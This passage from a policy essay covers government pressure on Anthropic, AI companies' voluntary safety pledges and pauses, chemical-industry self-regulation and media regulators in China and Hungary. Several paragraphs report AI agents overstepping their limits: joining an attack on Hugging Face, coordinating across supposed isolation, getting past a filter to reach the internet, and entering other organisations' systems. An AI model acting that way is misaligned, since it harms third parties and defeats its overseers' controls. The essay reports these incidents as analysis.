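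The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating developers. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the inquiry covered the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that it had begun weeks earlier, before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. The FTC can demand documents and sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. An inquiry in which the FTC asks several competitors the same questions is less useful for punishing one of them than the export letter was, and any later difference in their treatment will be easier to spot.

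### Whether an AI statute would have helped

The administration exercised this power without an AI regulator. It used procurement laws from 2010 and 2018, export controls, the government's freedom to choose its suppliers, and the president's authority to organise the executive branch. The lack of an AI statute did not protect Anthropic. The broadest measure against the company, a government-wide ban, began as a social media post.

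If the FRONTIER Act had been law in February 2026, a company's refusal to help with surveillance would not have met the act's test for suspending a model. A provisional order under the act would have lapsed after 45 days, whereas the designations had no end date. The D.C. Circuit did not hear arguments until 11 weeks after the designation.

But the bill would not have changed the procurement laws, so Hegseth could still have made the same designations. It would also have given the administration another threat to use when he met Amodei, such as a difficult audit of Anthropic's next model.

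Congress could address this dispute more directly by amending the laws that officials used. It could limit the 2018 act to suppliers with hostile intent, or specify that restrictions a supplier openly writes into its contract are not a supply chain risk. It could also invalidate any designation that officials announce before making the required findings. These changes would not require an AI regulator, and they would also protect suppliers in other industries.

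The dispute suggests that notifying Congress, a popular safeguard, may do little to restrain the executive. The defence procurement law requires the secretary to notify congressional committees, much as the FRONTIER Act would send every suspension order to Congress. Hegseth wrote to the committees but did not say which milder measures he had considered. Congress could hold hearings, but the designation took effect without its consent. Lin's court, which could set the measures aside, did far more to restrain him.

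Supporters of binding law can point out that the result depended on the wording. The government lost where Congress had written "an adversary" and won where it had written "any person". This is a reason to use narrow definitions in any AI statute. Such definitions are hard to write, however, since few people in 2018 would have guessed that "manipulate" might cover the way a company trains a chatbot.

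Lin's findings support those who want to keep strong powers from the state. On her reading, the government used a security law against a critic within days of a public disagreement. They can also point to the D.C. Circuit's deference to the executive during a war, when abuse may be hardest to detect. But the absence of AI regulation did not keep the government in check, so their argument supports reducing existing powers as well as refusing new ones.

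The episode supports starting AI governance with industry in one respect. Because Anthropic had written limits, the Pentagon had to make its demand in the open, where employees, journalists and judges could examine it. But the limits did not stop the military from looking for a supplier without them, and Anthropic needed a court to protect the rest of its government business.

Supporters of divided authority can also cite the courts, along with the former officials and employees of rival companies who filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Authority was less divided inside the executive branch, where civilian agencies dropped Claude because of the president's post, without making any findings of their own. Having multiple agencies therefore offered no protection.

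This evidence bears only indirectly on how far an AI regulator would help a government entrench itself, which is part of the sum in the previous section. It suggests that officials may use a power over AI companies for purposes that those who created it did not intend. It does not show that doing so keeps them in office, and the president's party lost both houses of Congress in November 2026, eight months after the ban.

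The new Democratic majority will find it easier to expose how officials use these powers than to take them away. When the new Congress meets in January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to summon officials, demand the Commerce Department's letters and ask who at the Justice Department intervened in which case. Congress could also attach conditions to the Pentagon's budget or rewrite the 2018 act, but President Trump could veto either, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses.

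## Whether company rules hold when they become costly

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop Anthropic's limits on military use. The same day, Anthropic published a new safety policy that left out an old promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. The company kept the military limits, although it later told a court that the government's response could cost it several billion dollars in revenue. These two decisions support opposite conclusions about whether company rules hold, so studies that cover many companies and many promises are a better place to start.

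### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies had joined a year later. The commitments included searching models for dangerous flaws before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They set no penalties for companies that broke them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what evidence all 16 companies could show of keeping the commitments by the end of 2024.

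"Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators that use the White House's wording. Two researchers separately checked each company's publications for evidence, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their co-authors. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%.

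The companies scored highest, averaging 92%, on helping people identify AI-generated sound and pictures, but half of them made no models that produce either and so met the promise automatically. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they would want customers to know anyway. They averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 scored zero. (The paper gives 22.9% in one place, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may have raised scores, or more careful companies may have been more likely to join. Some of the low scorers also build few models of their own, so they had less to protect.

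A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company had kept a promise, so the company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. In other ways the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. Few of the indicators required a sacrifice comparable to delaying a launch, so the study is weak evidence about whether companies keep promises that become costly.

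### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to that question because it tracks what happened to companies' pledges to pause. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. The institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

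| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger thresholds. It concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

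Reviewers also found that some frameworks do not fully specify how the company would decide whether to release a model. xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to the release decision. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and at OpenAI, the leadership could overrule the safety advisers.

Mistral's last place is weaker evidence against binding law than it may seem. The company is based in the European Union, but the AI Office could not enforce the AI Act's duties on such companies until two months after the cutoff for evidence.

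The grades should be read with some caution because the Future of Life Institute says that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey, and each expert chose how to weigh the indicators. The indicators include whether a company engaged with the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could therefore lose marks for holding a different opinion about AI, whatever its safety practices.

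### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The old policy set capability levels and the protections each required, Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Semafor reported that under the February 2026 version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

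Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a published safety roadmap, risk reports, and outside review of those reports. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a lot about the policy's benefits and shortcomings and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to Firstpost, Anthropic was blunter with Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

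The argument from competition is serious because a company that pauses alone bears the full loss from pausing but achieves only a small part of the benefit of a joint pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe. If all five pause, the risk falls by five points. If only one pauses, it falls by one point at best, and by less if that company's customers and staff move to the other four.

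But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. Competition has since become fiercer and the models more capable, which turned a pause from a remote possibility into something the company might have to do. Outsiders most needed the company to keep its pledge at that point.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the revised policy by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise it. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up on hard commitments and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable. He also credits the old policy with prompting OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own frameworks, an idea that California and New York later put into law.

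The defence is accurate, but it also supports the critics' main point. A promise that a company may rewrite is useful as a statement of its current intentions, and Anthropic had issued three further versions by 26 May. California's SB 53 would not have stopped the change, because it holds a developer only to its currently published framework.

### The pauses of 2026

A few months later, OpenAI's rules did slow it down. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Its framework requires safeguards at that level even during development. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

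On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader pause, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. For two weeks it had halted the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. According to its own account, *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Six days after that run resumed, the company began releasing Astra to selected customers but reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

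OpenAI halted work again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a filter that should have blocked its internet access and queried an outside chatbot on the 20th. The company ended that run. It then said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

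Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had entered three other organisations' systems during tests.

These decisions count against the view that no company will slow down unless its rivals do, since neither company waited for the other. But the companies mostly stopped after incidents that had already embarrassed them, and a developer whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits. By late August the European Commission had sent its first requests for information and the FTC's inquiry was under way, so pausing then protected the company as well as the public. Anthropic's abandoned pledge, by contrast, was about catastrophes that had not happened, so there was no victim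 to sue and no incident for a regulator to ask about.

Outsiders could check very little of this. They can see that a product has not been released, but not why. Training pauses happen inside a company's data centres, and the public knew of these pauses mainly because the companies announced them. The reason for the September pause is also hard to establish. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, linked it to the agent that contacted the chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

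Outside investigators learned much more about the attack on Hugging Face than anyone could have worked out from a company's blog post. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

### Developers who ask for limits on themselves

While weakening their own pledges, the leading developers began to call for collective ones. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All of them made this conditional on well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others could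 verify. The developers did not say what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which Anthropic would apply only to the very best models, is part of the same campaign for restraint.

If every developer promises to stop once the others have stopped, they may all stop or all carry on without anyone breaking a promise. To move from carrying on to stopping, they need someone they all trust to confirm that the others have stopped.

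Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, addresses that problem. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

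An embedded evaluator with access to the training systems could see whether a run has stopped, which the summer's pauses left unclear. How much the public gains depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators, and on whether they may publish findings the company dislikes. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss after an unwelcome report is a weak check. The promise had not become an industry rule by the end of September, when both companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside assessment but does not require assessors to work inside a developer.

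Both companies have also asked for binding law. Anthropic proposed mandatory outside testing in June. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, Reuters reported. Companies may have selfish reasons to ask for regulation, as David Sacks alleges of Anthropic. But developers concede the main argument for binding law when they say they cannot hold back for long on their own.

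### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The text is two pages long, including a page for signatures.

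The accord calls for internal controls that cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers in particular, and that keep models from breaking into computer systems in unintended ways. The company's own team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" both assess whether the controls work, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An independent board committee then makes sure the company fixes any problems.

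The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose who examines it and against what standard. The auditor's report goes to the board, and none of the accord's four steps requires the company to publish it. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The accord contains no penalties, although the FTC might treat a broken public promise as deception.

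The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. It focuses on frontier models and makes a specific group of directors responsible for following up. But like the 2023 commitments, it doesn't require companies to show the public what they have done, which Wang and colleagues considered the main flaw of the earlier scheme. The accord is also more demanding for some signatories than for others. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so an honest auditor would have many problems to report there.

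The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hope to launch by early 2027 could set some of them, though OpenAI was already talking about it in September and the plan involves only three of the six companies. Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and within a week he announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton. Neither step gives the public a way to find out whether a company has hired an auditor or what the auditor found.

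### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical makers tried self-regulation for long enough that researchers could measure the results. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's main trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt. They contained more than 100 management practices.

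The codes required member companies to have procedures for reducing waste but set no target for how much to reduce. Members assessed their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so for breaking the codes.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of the most toxic substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of a mild solvent. From these totals they calculated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a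 given year. If the formula predicted 45 units, a plant that emitted 60 was dirty for its kind and one that emitted 30 was clean.

Firms that joined Responsible Care polluted more than comparable firms that stayed out, and they improved more slowly after joining. The difference in the rate of improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They are therefore fairly confident that the programme did not speed up its members' progress, but less sure that it slowed that progress.

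The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have worked as a smokescreen, since companies that followed the codes only on paper looked much like those that followed them in practice, and campaigners may have turned their attention to non-members. They also mention a more innocent explanation, that members may have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were and left them less to cut.

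Defenders replied that the programme had changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), one of them cited its modernised management system and a new security programme with outside verification. From 2005 the association required every member to obtain third-party certification. Yet *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants followed from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

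That is discouraging for anyone who expects auditors alone to make the White House accord work. One possible reason for the result is that a certifier can confirm that a company has the right procedures without checking how much it pollutes. Under the accord, an auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what those controls are meant to do.

### Conditions under which company rules hold

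A company that cares only about its own interests will keep a costly rule if breaking it would cost more. Let *G* be what the company gains by breaking the rule, *p* the chance that outsiders find out, *F* the legal penalty and *R* the loss of customers and trust. The company keeps the rule if

*p* × (*F* + *R*) > *G*

Suppose that skipping a safety test would save a developer $300 million, that getting caught would cost it $1 billion in lost business, and that the chance of getting caught is 20%. The expected loss is $200 million, so a developer that considered only money would skip the test. If an embedded evaluator raised the chance of getting caught to 50%, the expected loss would be $500 million, and the developer would run the test. A fine of $1 million, the most that California can seek for a violation, would barely change the calculation. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would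 be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion, which would raise the expected loss to $500 million even if the chance of getting caught stayed at 20%. Apart from the two legal maximums, these figures are invented, and many people at AI companies care about safety for its own sake. But the example shows why an embedded evaluator can affect a developer's decision more than a small fine can.

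It also shows why a company's freedom to amend its own rules is so damaging. A company that openly rewrites its policy hasn't broken it, so *F* is zero, and being open about the change probably keeps *R* low too. A rule is harder to escape if the company needs someone else's consent to weaken it or has to give a year's notice.

The number of competitors affects *G*. When there are few, a company that holds back can see whether the others are doing the same. But if one defects, the gain from following it may be large.

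| Scheme | Who sees the results | Penalty for breaking the rules | Public authority behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators' institute (INPO) | Rival chief executives, the insurer | Embarrassment, dearer insurance | A regulator that can close a plant |
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | The association, from members' own reports | Expulsion, never used | None enforcing the codes |
| White House commitments, 2023 | The public, if a company publishes | None | None |
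| White House accord, 2026 | The company's board | None in the text | None so far |

INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, and they competed less with each other because the government regulated electricity. King and Lenox conclude from the contrast that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as officials, independent certifiers, or journalists and campaigners with good data. King adds in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

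Frontier AI companies have few competitors, which helps their rules hold. But their conduct is much less visible than the chemical industry's was, because no law makes developers publish anything as easy to compare as tonnes of emissions. Penalties are small in the United States and larger in Europe. The threat of new laws exists, but it is weak if companies expect to move faster than legislators, and Amodei describes political institutions as very slow.

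Industry rules seem to work best when a public authority backs them with a power it seldom uses. They cannot fully replace that power, which is uncomfortable for people who distrust the state. But a court that can enforce a published promise, or a law that gives evaluators access and protects them from dismissal, would supply some of the pressure without a licensing agency and give officials little power to abuse. A president who tells companies to police themselves and resists new safety rules removes one of the motives that nuclear operators had, which was to avoid stricter federal regulation. For now, the pressure on American developers comes mainly from the US states, the courts and the European Union.

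## What happens to regulators when a government entrenches itself

The history of regulators in China, Hungary and the United States gives some idea of how much an AI licensing power might help a government stay in office. China's ruling party has never had to win a competitive national election. Hungary's Fidesz party won one in 2010 and then remade the institutions that were supposed to check it. In the United States, a president took control of agencies that Congress had meant to be partly independent of him.

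### China's rules for generative AI

The Communist Party already controlled China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, so nobody had to take it over. The regulator could order websites to delete material long before chatbots existed. In August 2023 it extended this authority to AI output through the Interim Measures for generative AI, which it issued with six other government bodies. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or companies' internal use.

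Developers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the regulator. This filing works much like a licence when officials can delay a launch by not accepting it. The measures require AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The same article also requires developers to prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property.

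A technical standard from February 2024, since replaced by a national standard, shows how developers could test compliance with the political duty. A developer needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it sampled had to be acceptable. It also needed at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse 95% of them. In a separate set of at least 500 questions, some about China's political system and history, the model could refuse no more than 5%. The model therefore had to answer some political questions in a way officials would accept, rather than refuse them all.

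Other Chinese rules protect consumers in ways that many democracies would recognise. Since September 2025, services have had to label AI-generated content visibly and put identifying data in the file. Labels help people spot faked videos. A user may ask for a version without the visible label, but the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. That record could also help the police find out who made a satirical picture of a leader.

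China's rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft its regulator published in December 2025 would have required services to remind users to take a break after two hours and to bring in a human if someone threatened suicide. It also banned content that endangered national security. The first two requirements may help a lonely teenager whatever the Communist Party's motives, and another country could copy them without the security ban. But in China the same regulator enforces all three, so a company that needs its goodwill on child safety has a reason to be careful about politics too.

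The political effect on models is measurable. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested Chinese and American models on 145 political questions. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. That report comes from a rival government, but it is consistent with Pan and Xu's findings.

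Neither comparison isolates the effect of the 2023 measures. A model trained on Chinese websites learns from text that censors have already edited, so it might avoid some subjects even if nobody tested its answers. The regulator can still stop a developer from correcting the bias.

### Facial recognition after protests

The best evidence that AI helps a government stay in control comes from what officials buy. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, matched almost three million Chinese government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 to 9,267 episodes of unrest from a database of news reports. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and more of the high-resolution cameras that go with it, in the quarter after unrest in their area.

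It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places that buy most are also the places where officials expect trouble. Beraja and his colleagues therefore used weather that makes protests more likely whether or not the local police have new cameras. The same weather led to less unrest in areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition than it did elsewhere. This supports the view that the technology deters protest, though the economists could not measure its effect directly.

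The contracts also helped the companies. Firms that won one produced about 49% more software products over the next two years than before, including products for commercial customers, and firms without contracts were not detectably harmed. Both the ruling party and the industry have a reason to continue, since the party faces less unrest and the industry gains money and experience.

This loop works through public purchasing and does not depend on a regulator that can block a model. Stopping a democratic government from doing the same would require limiting what its police may buy and which data they may use.

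### Hungary's Media Council

Before 2010, each party in Hungary's parliament nominated members of the broadcasting regulator. Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán, won a two-thirds majority that year and replaced the regulator with a Media Council, which awards radio frequencies and supervises broadcasters. Parliament elected its members to nine-year terms by a two-thirds vote.

A long term can protect a regulator's independence by freeing it from worrying about reappointment, and a two-thirds vote normally forces parties to agree on a candidate. But a party that holds two-thirds of the seats can fill every place by itself. In autumn 2021 the council's chair, Monika Karas, resigned a few months before an election, although her term ran until after it. She said she wanted new professional challenges. According to Index's *A közszolgálati egyetem egykori rektora lett a Médiatanács elnöke* (2021), Parliament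 chose András Koltay as her successor by 134 votes to 5. His term would have run past the next two elections.

The council's best-known decision concerned Klubrádió, a Budapest station critical of the government. Its licence ran for seven years from 2014, with the option of five more. The council refused to renew it because the station had twice broken a rule requiring monthly reports on its broadcasting quotas. The council then invited bids for the frequency and rejected Klubrádió's because of errors in the programme schedule and the station's five years of negative net worth. Klubrádió has broadcast only on the internet since February 2021.

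Karas said that the council had no choice but to refuse renewal, because the media law ruled it out after repeated infringements. In a statement quoted in Propeller's *Megszólalt a médiatanács elnöke a Klubrádió-ügyben*, she added that the council had refused renewal to 12 stations during her time in office, and that some of them had won their old frequency back in a new tender. She also said that Klubrádió had not appealed when it was first penalised.

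The EU's highest court found that Hungary had broken EU law at both stages. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-92/23* (2026) held that automatic refusal was disproportionate because it applied even to minor formal breaches that the station had already been punished for and had corrected. The Court also found that the errors in the schedule were minor, that the call for bids had set no net worth requirement, and that Hungary had breached freedom of expression.

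Visegrad Insight's *Orbán Lost Licence to Silence Hungarian Media* (2026) argues that the grounds were so minor that the council was evidently trying to silence a critic. The judgment did not depend on proving that motive, which is useful in a case like this. Karas may have been right that the law left the council no choice at renewal, but that does not excuse its conduct in the tender, where it used a condition it had never published.

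The case complicates the argument that clear rules restrain officials. Published criteria make unequal treatment easier to see, but a legislature can also write a rule so strict that many firms will break it, then let the regulator choose among them when they bid or apply again. An AI law that automatically barred a developer after two late incident reports would carry this danger, because developers do not always know what their agents have done and any of them could report late. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by requiring penalties to fit the breach and requiring regulators to judge any tender or new application only by criteria published beforehand.

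An appeal also has to be decided in time. The judgment came on 26 February 2026, five years after Klubrádió left the air. A radio station with loyal listeners can survive that long online, but an AI model withdrawn for five years would be obsolete when it returned.

Hungary also had a body that could intimidate people without controlling a licence. The Sovereignty Protection Office, created in December 2023, could investigate people and organisations suspected of serving foreign interests and publish its conclusions. In February 2026, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, found that the threat of an investigation and a stigmatising report could lead journalists to censor themselves (Wahl, 2026, *Hungary*). Her opinion did not bind the Court. Mild AI rules could carry a similar risk, because even a power to ask questions and publish the answers can be used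 to intimidate people if officials may choose their targets and write the accusations themselves.

### Facial recognition at banned marches

On 18 March 2025 the Hungarian parliament passed a law allowing bans on LGBT demonstrations such as Budapest Pride. Taking part in a banned march became a petty offence, and police were allowed to identify marchers with facial recognition. The government said it was protecting children, according to CMS's *Hungary amends constitutional and statutory provisions on the right of assembly*, and parliament amended the constitution in April to support the ban.

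Hungary already had a central facial-image system when parliament passed the 2025 law. Lawmakers had authorised it in 2016 for use against terrorists and international criminals. Qubit's *A Tisza-kormány feladata lenne az arcfelismerő rendszerekről szóló törvény eltörlése* (2026) explains that the system draws on photographs from identity cards, driving licences and passports, so most Hungarians are already in a searchable database. Before the 2025 law, the police could use the system for a petty offence only if the offence carried a custodial sentence. Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY* reports that they can now use it for any petty offence, even jaywalking.

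The change let the authorities fine peaceful people using a system meant for finding dangerous ones. Biometric Update put the maximum fine at €550. The authorities could collect fines like a tax, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, said people had no effective way to challenge them.

The Hungarian law was an early test of the EU's AI Act. The Act's ban on real-time facial recognition by police in public places had begun to apply the month before, with exceptions for uses such as preventing a terrorist attack. The Act has lighter rules for searching recorded footage later, so the dispute was partly about how quickly the Hungarian system worked. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, called the planned use a clear breach. A legal analysis, *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights*,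 concluded that the law violated both the Act and the EU's charter of rights.

The Act gave campaigners a strong argument but little immediate help. It relies on national authorities to supervise how the police use AI, so Hungarian authorities would have had to act against their own government. The European Commission could have taken Hungary to court, but the Klubrádió case shows how long that can take. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by ECNL, a network that supports civil society groups, describes pressing the Commission to do its job.

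The organisers won at least once in the national courts. The police banned a march in May 2025, and five days later Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, quashed a police decision, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026). Budapest Pride went ahead that summer and was the largest Hungary had seen. The police started no proceedings against participants, but prosecutors charged organisers the following February.

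Máté Szabó of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told Qubit that the cameras had already shown people that attending a march could lead to identification later. The record turnout suggests that many people were undeterred. Others may have stayed at home, but nobody can count them. The police's restraint also meant there were no fines from the march that a court could use to test whether the system complied with the AI Act.

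### What the new government replaced and what it kept

Fidesz lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won 141 of the 199 seats on a turnout of 79%, the highest since Hungary became a democracy in 1990. Orbán conceded after 16 years in office. Freedman (2026) observes in *The straitjacket of power* that Orbán had seemed to have embedded his rule by comprehensively taking over institutions and the media.

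Tisza submitted a media bill on 12 June, and parliament passed it 11 days later by 145 votes to 39, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts media law, effectively abolishing current public media* (2026). The law ended the terms of every member of the Media Council, the media regulator. The International Press Institute's *Hungary* (2026) welcomed the law as a step towards restoring press freedom and accepted the reasons for passing it quickly, but noted that there had been no public consultation.

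The nine-year terms therefore gave the council no protection against a new majority. An awkward precedent is the 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that Orbán's government broke EU law by ending the data protection supervisor's term early. Tisza can argue that the members it removed were part of a captured system, and a government that could never remove such people would have to share power with its predecessor's appointees until 2030. But the next government could use the same argument to remove Tisza's appointees.

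Parliament chooses the new council's chair after an open call. The government's side and the opposition each nominate three of the other six members, and each nominee needs the votes of two-thirds of the members of parliament present. Their terms end when the next parliament forms, so no government can choose the council that serves under its successor. This makes the council somewhat less independent of the current majority in order to prevent a past majority from keeping control of it, which seems a reasonable lesson to draw from the Koltay appointment.

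The two-thirds rule has again proved weak, because Tisza can elect its own nominees without help and reject the opposition's. With all 199 members present, a candidate needs 133 votes, and Tisza has 141. Népszava's *Megválasztották Polyák Gábort a Médiatanács elnökévé* reports that on 22 September parliament elected Gábor Polyák, a media lawyer, as chair by 132 votes to 52, but rejected the nominees of Fidesz and its ally, the KDNP. A committee had backed both nominees the day before.

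The KDNP accused Tisza of breaking its own law, and both parties walked out (Infostart, *Megalakult a médiatanács, de nem választották meg az összes tagot*, 2026). Three weeks later the same two nominees lost by a wider margin, with 52 votes for the Fidesz candidate and 131 against (Infostart, *Lezajlott a szavazás a Médiatanács tagjairól*, 2026). Parliament did elect a different KDNP nominee on 19 October (Infostart, *Megszűnik a Nemzeti Sportrádió*, 2026). So the opposition is represented, but the majority has shown that it can decide who represents it.

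Other decisions also kept or widened the government's reach. ma.hu's *Pont került a végére, ki vezeti a médiahatóságot a következő években* (2026) reports that Polyák became president of the wider media and communications authority as well, on the prime minister's proposal. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the council now also supervises procedures on political advertisements and posters. That may help clean up Hungarian campaigns, but it makes the choice of the council's members matter more at the next election.

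In July, Tisza, Hungary's governing party, planned to take away independent regulators' power to issue binding rules. It dropped the idea after the news magazine HVG pointed out that this could lead to EU infringement proceedings, according to *A HVG cikke után a Tisza visszalép* (Domány, 2026). The government had a strong reason to avoid a dispute with the EU, which was withholding around €10.4 billion from Hungary over rule-of-law concerns when the government took office.

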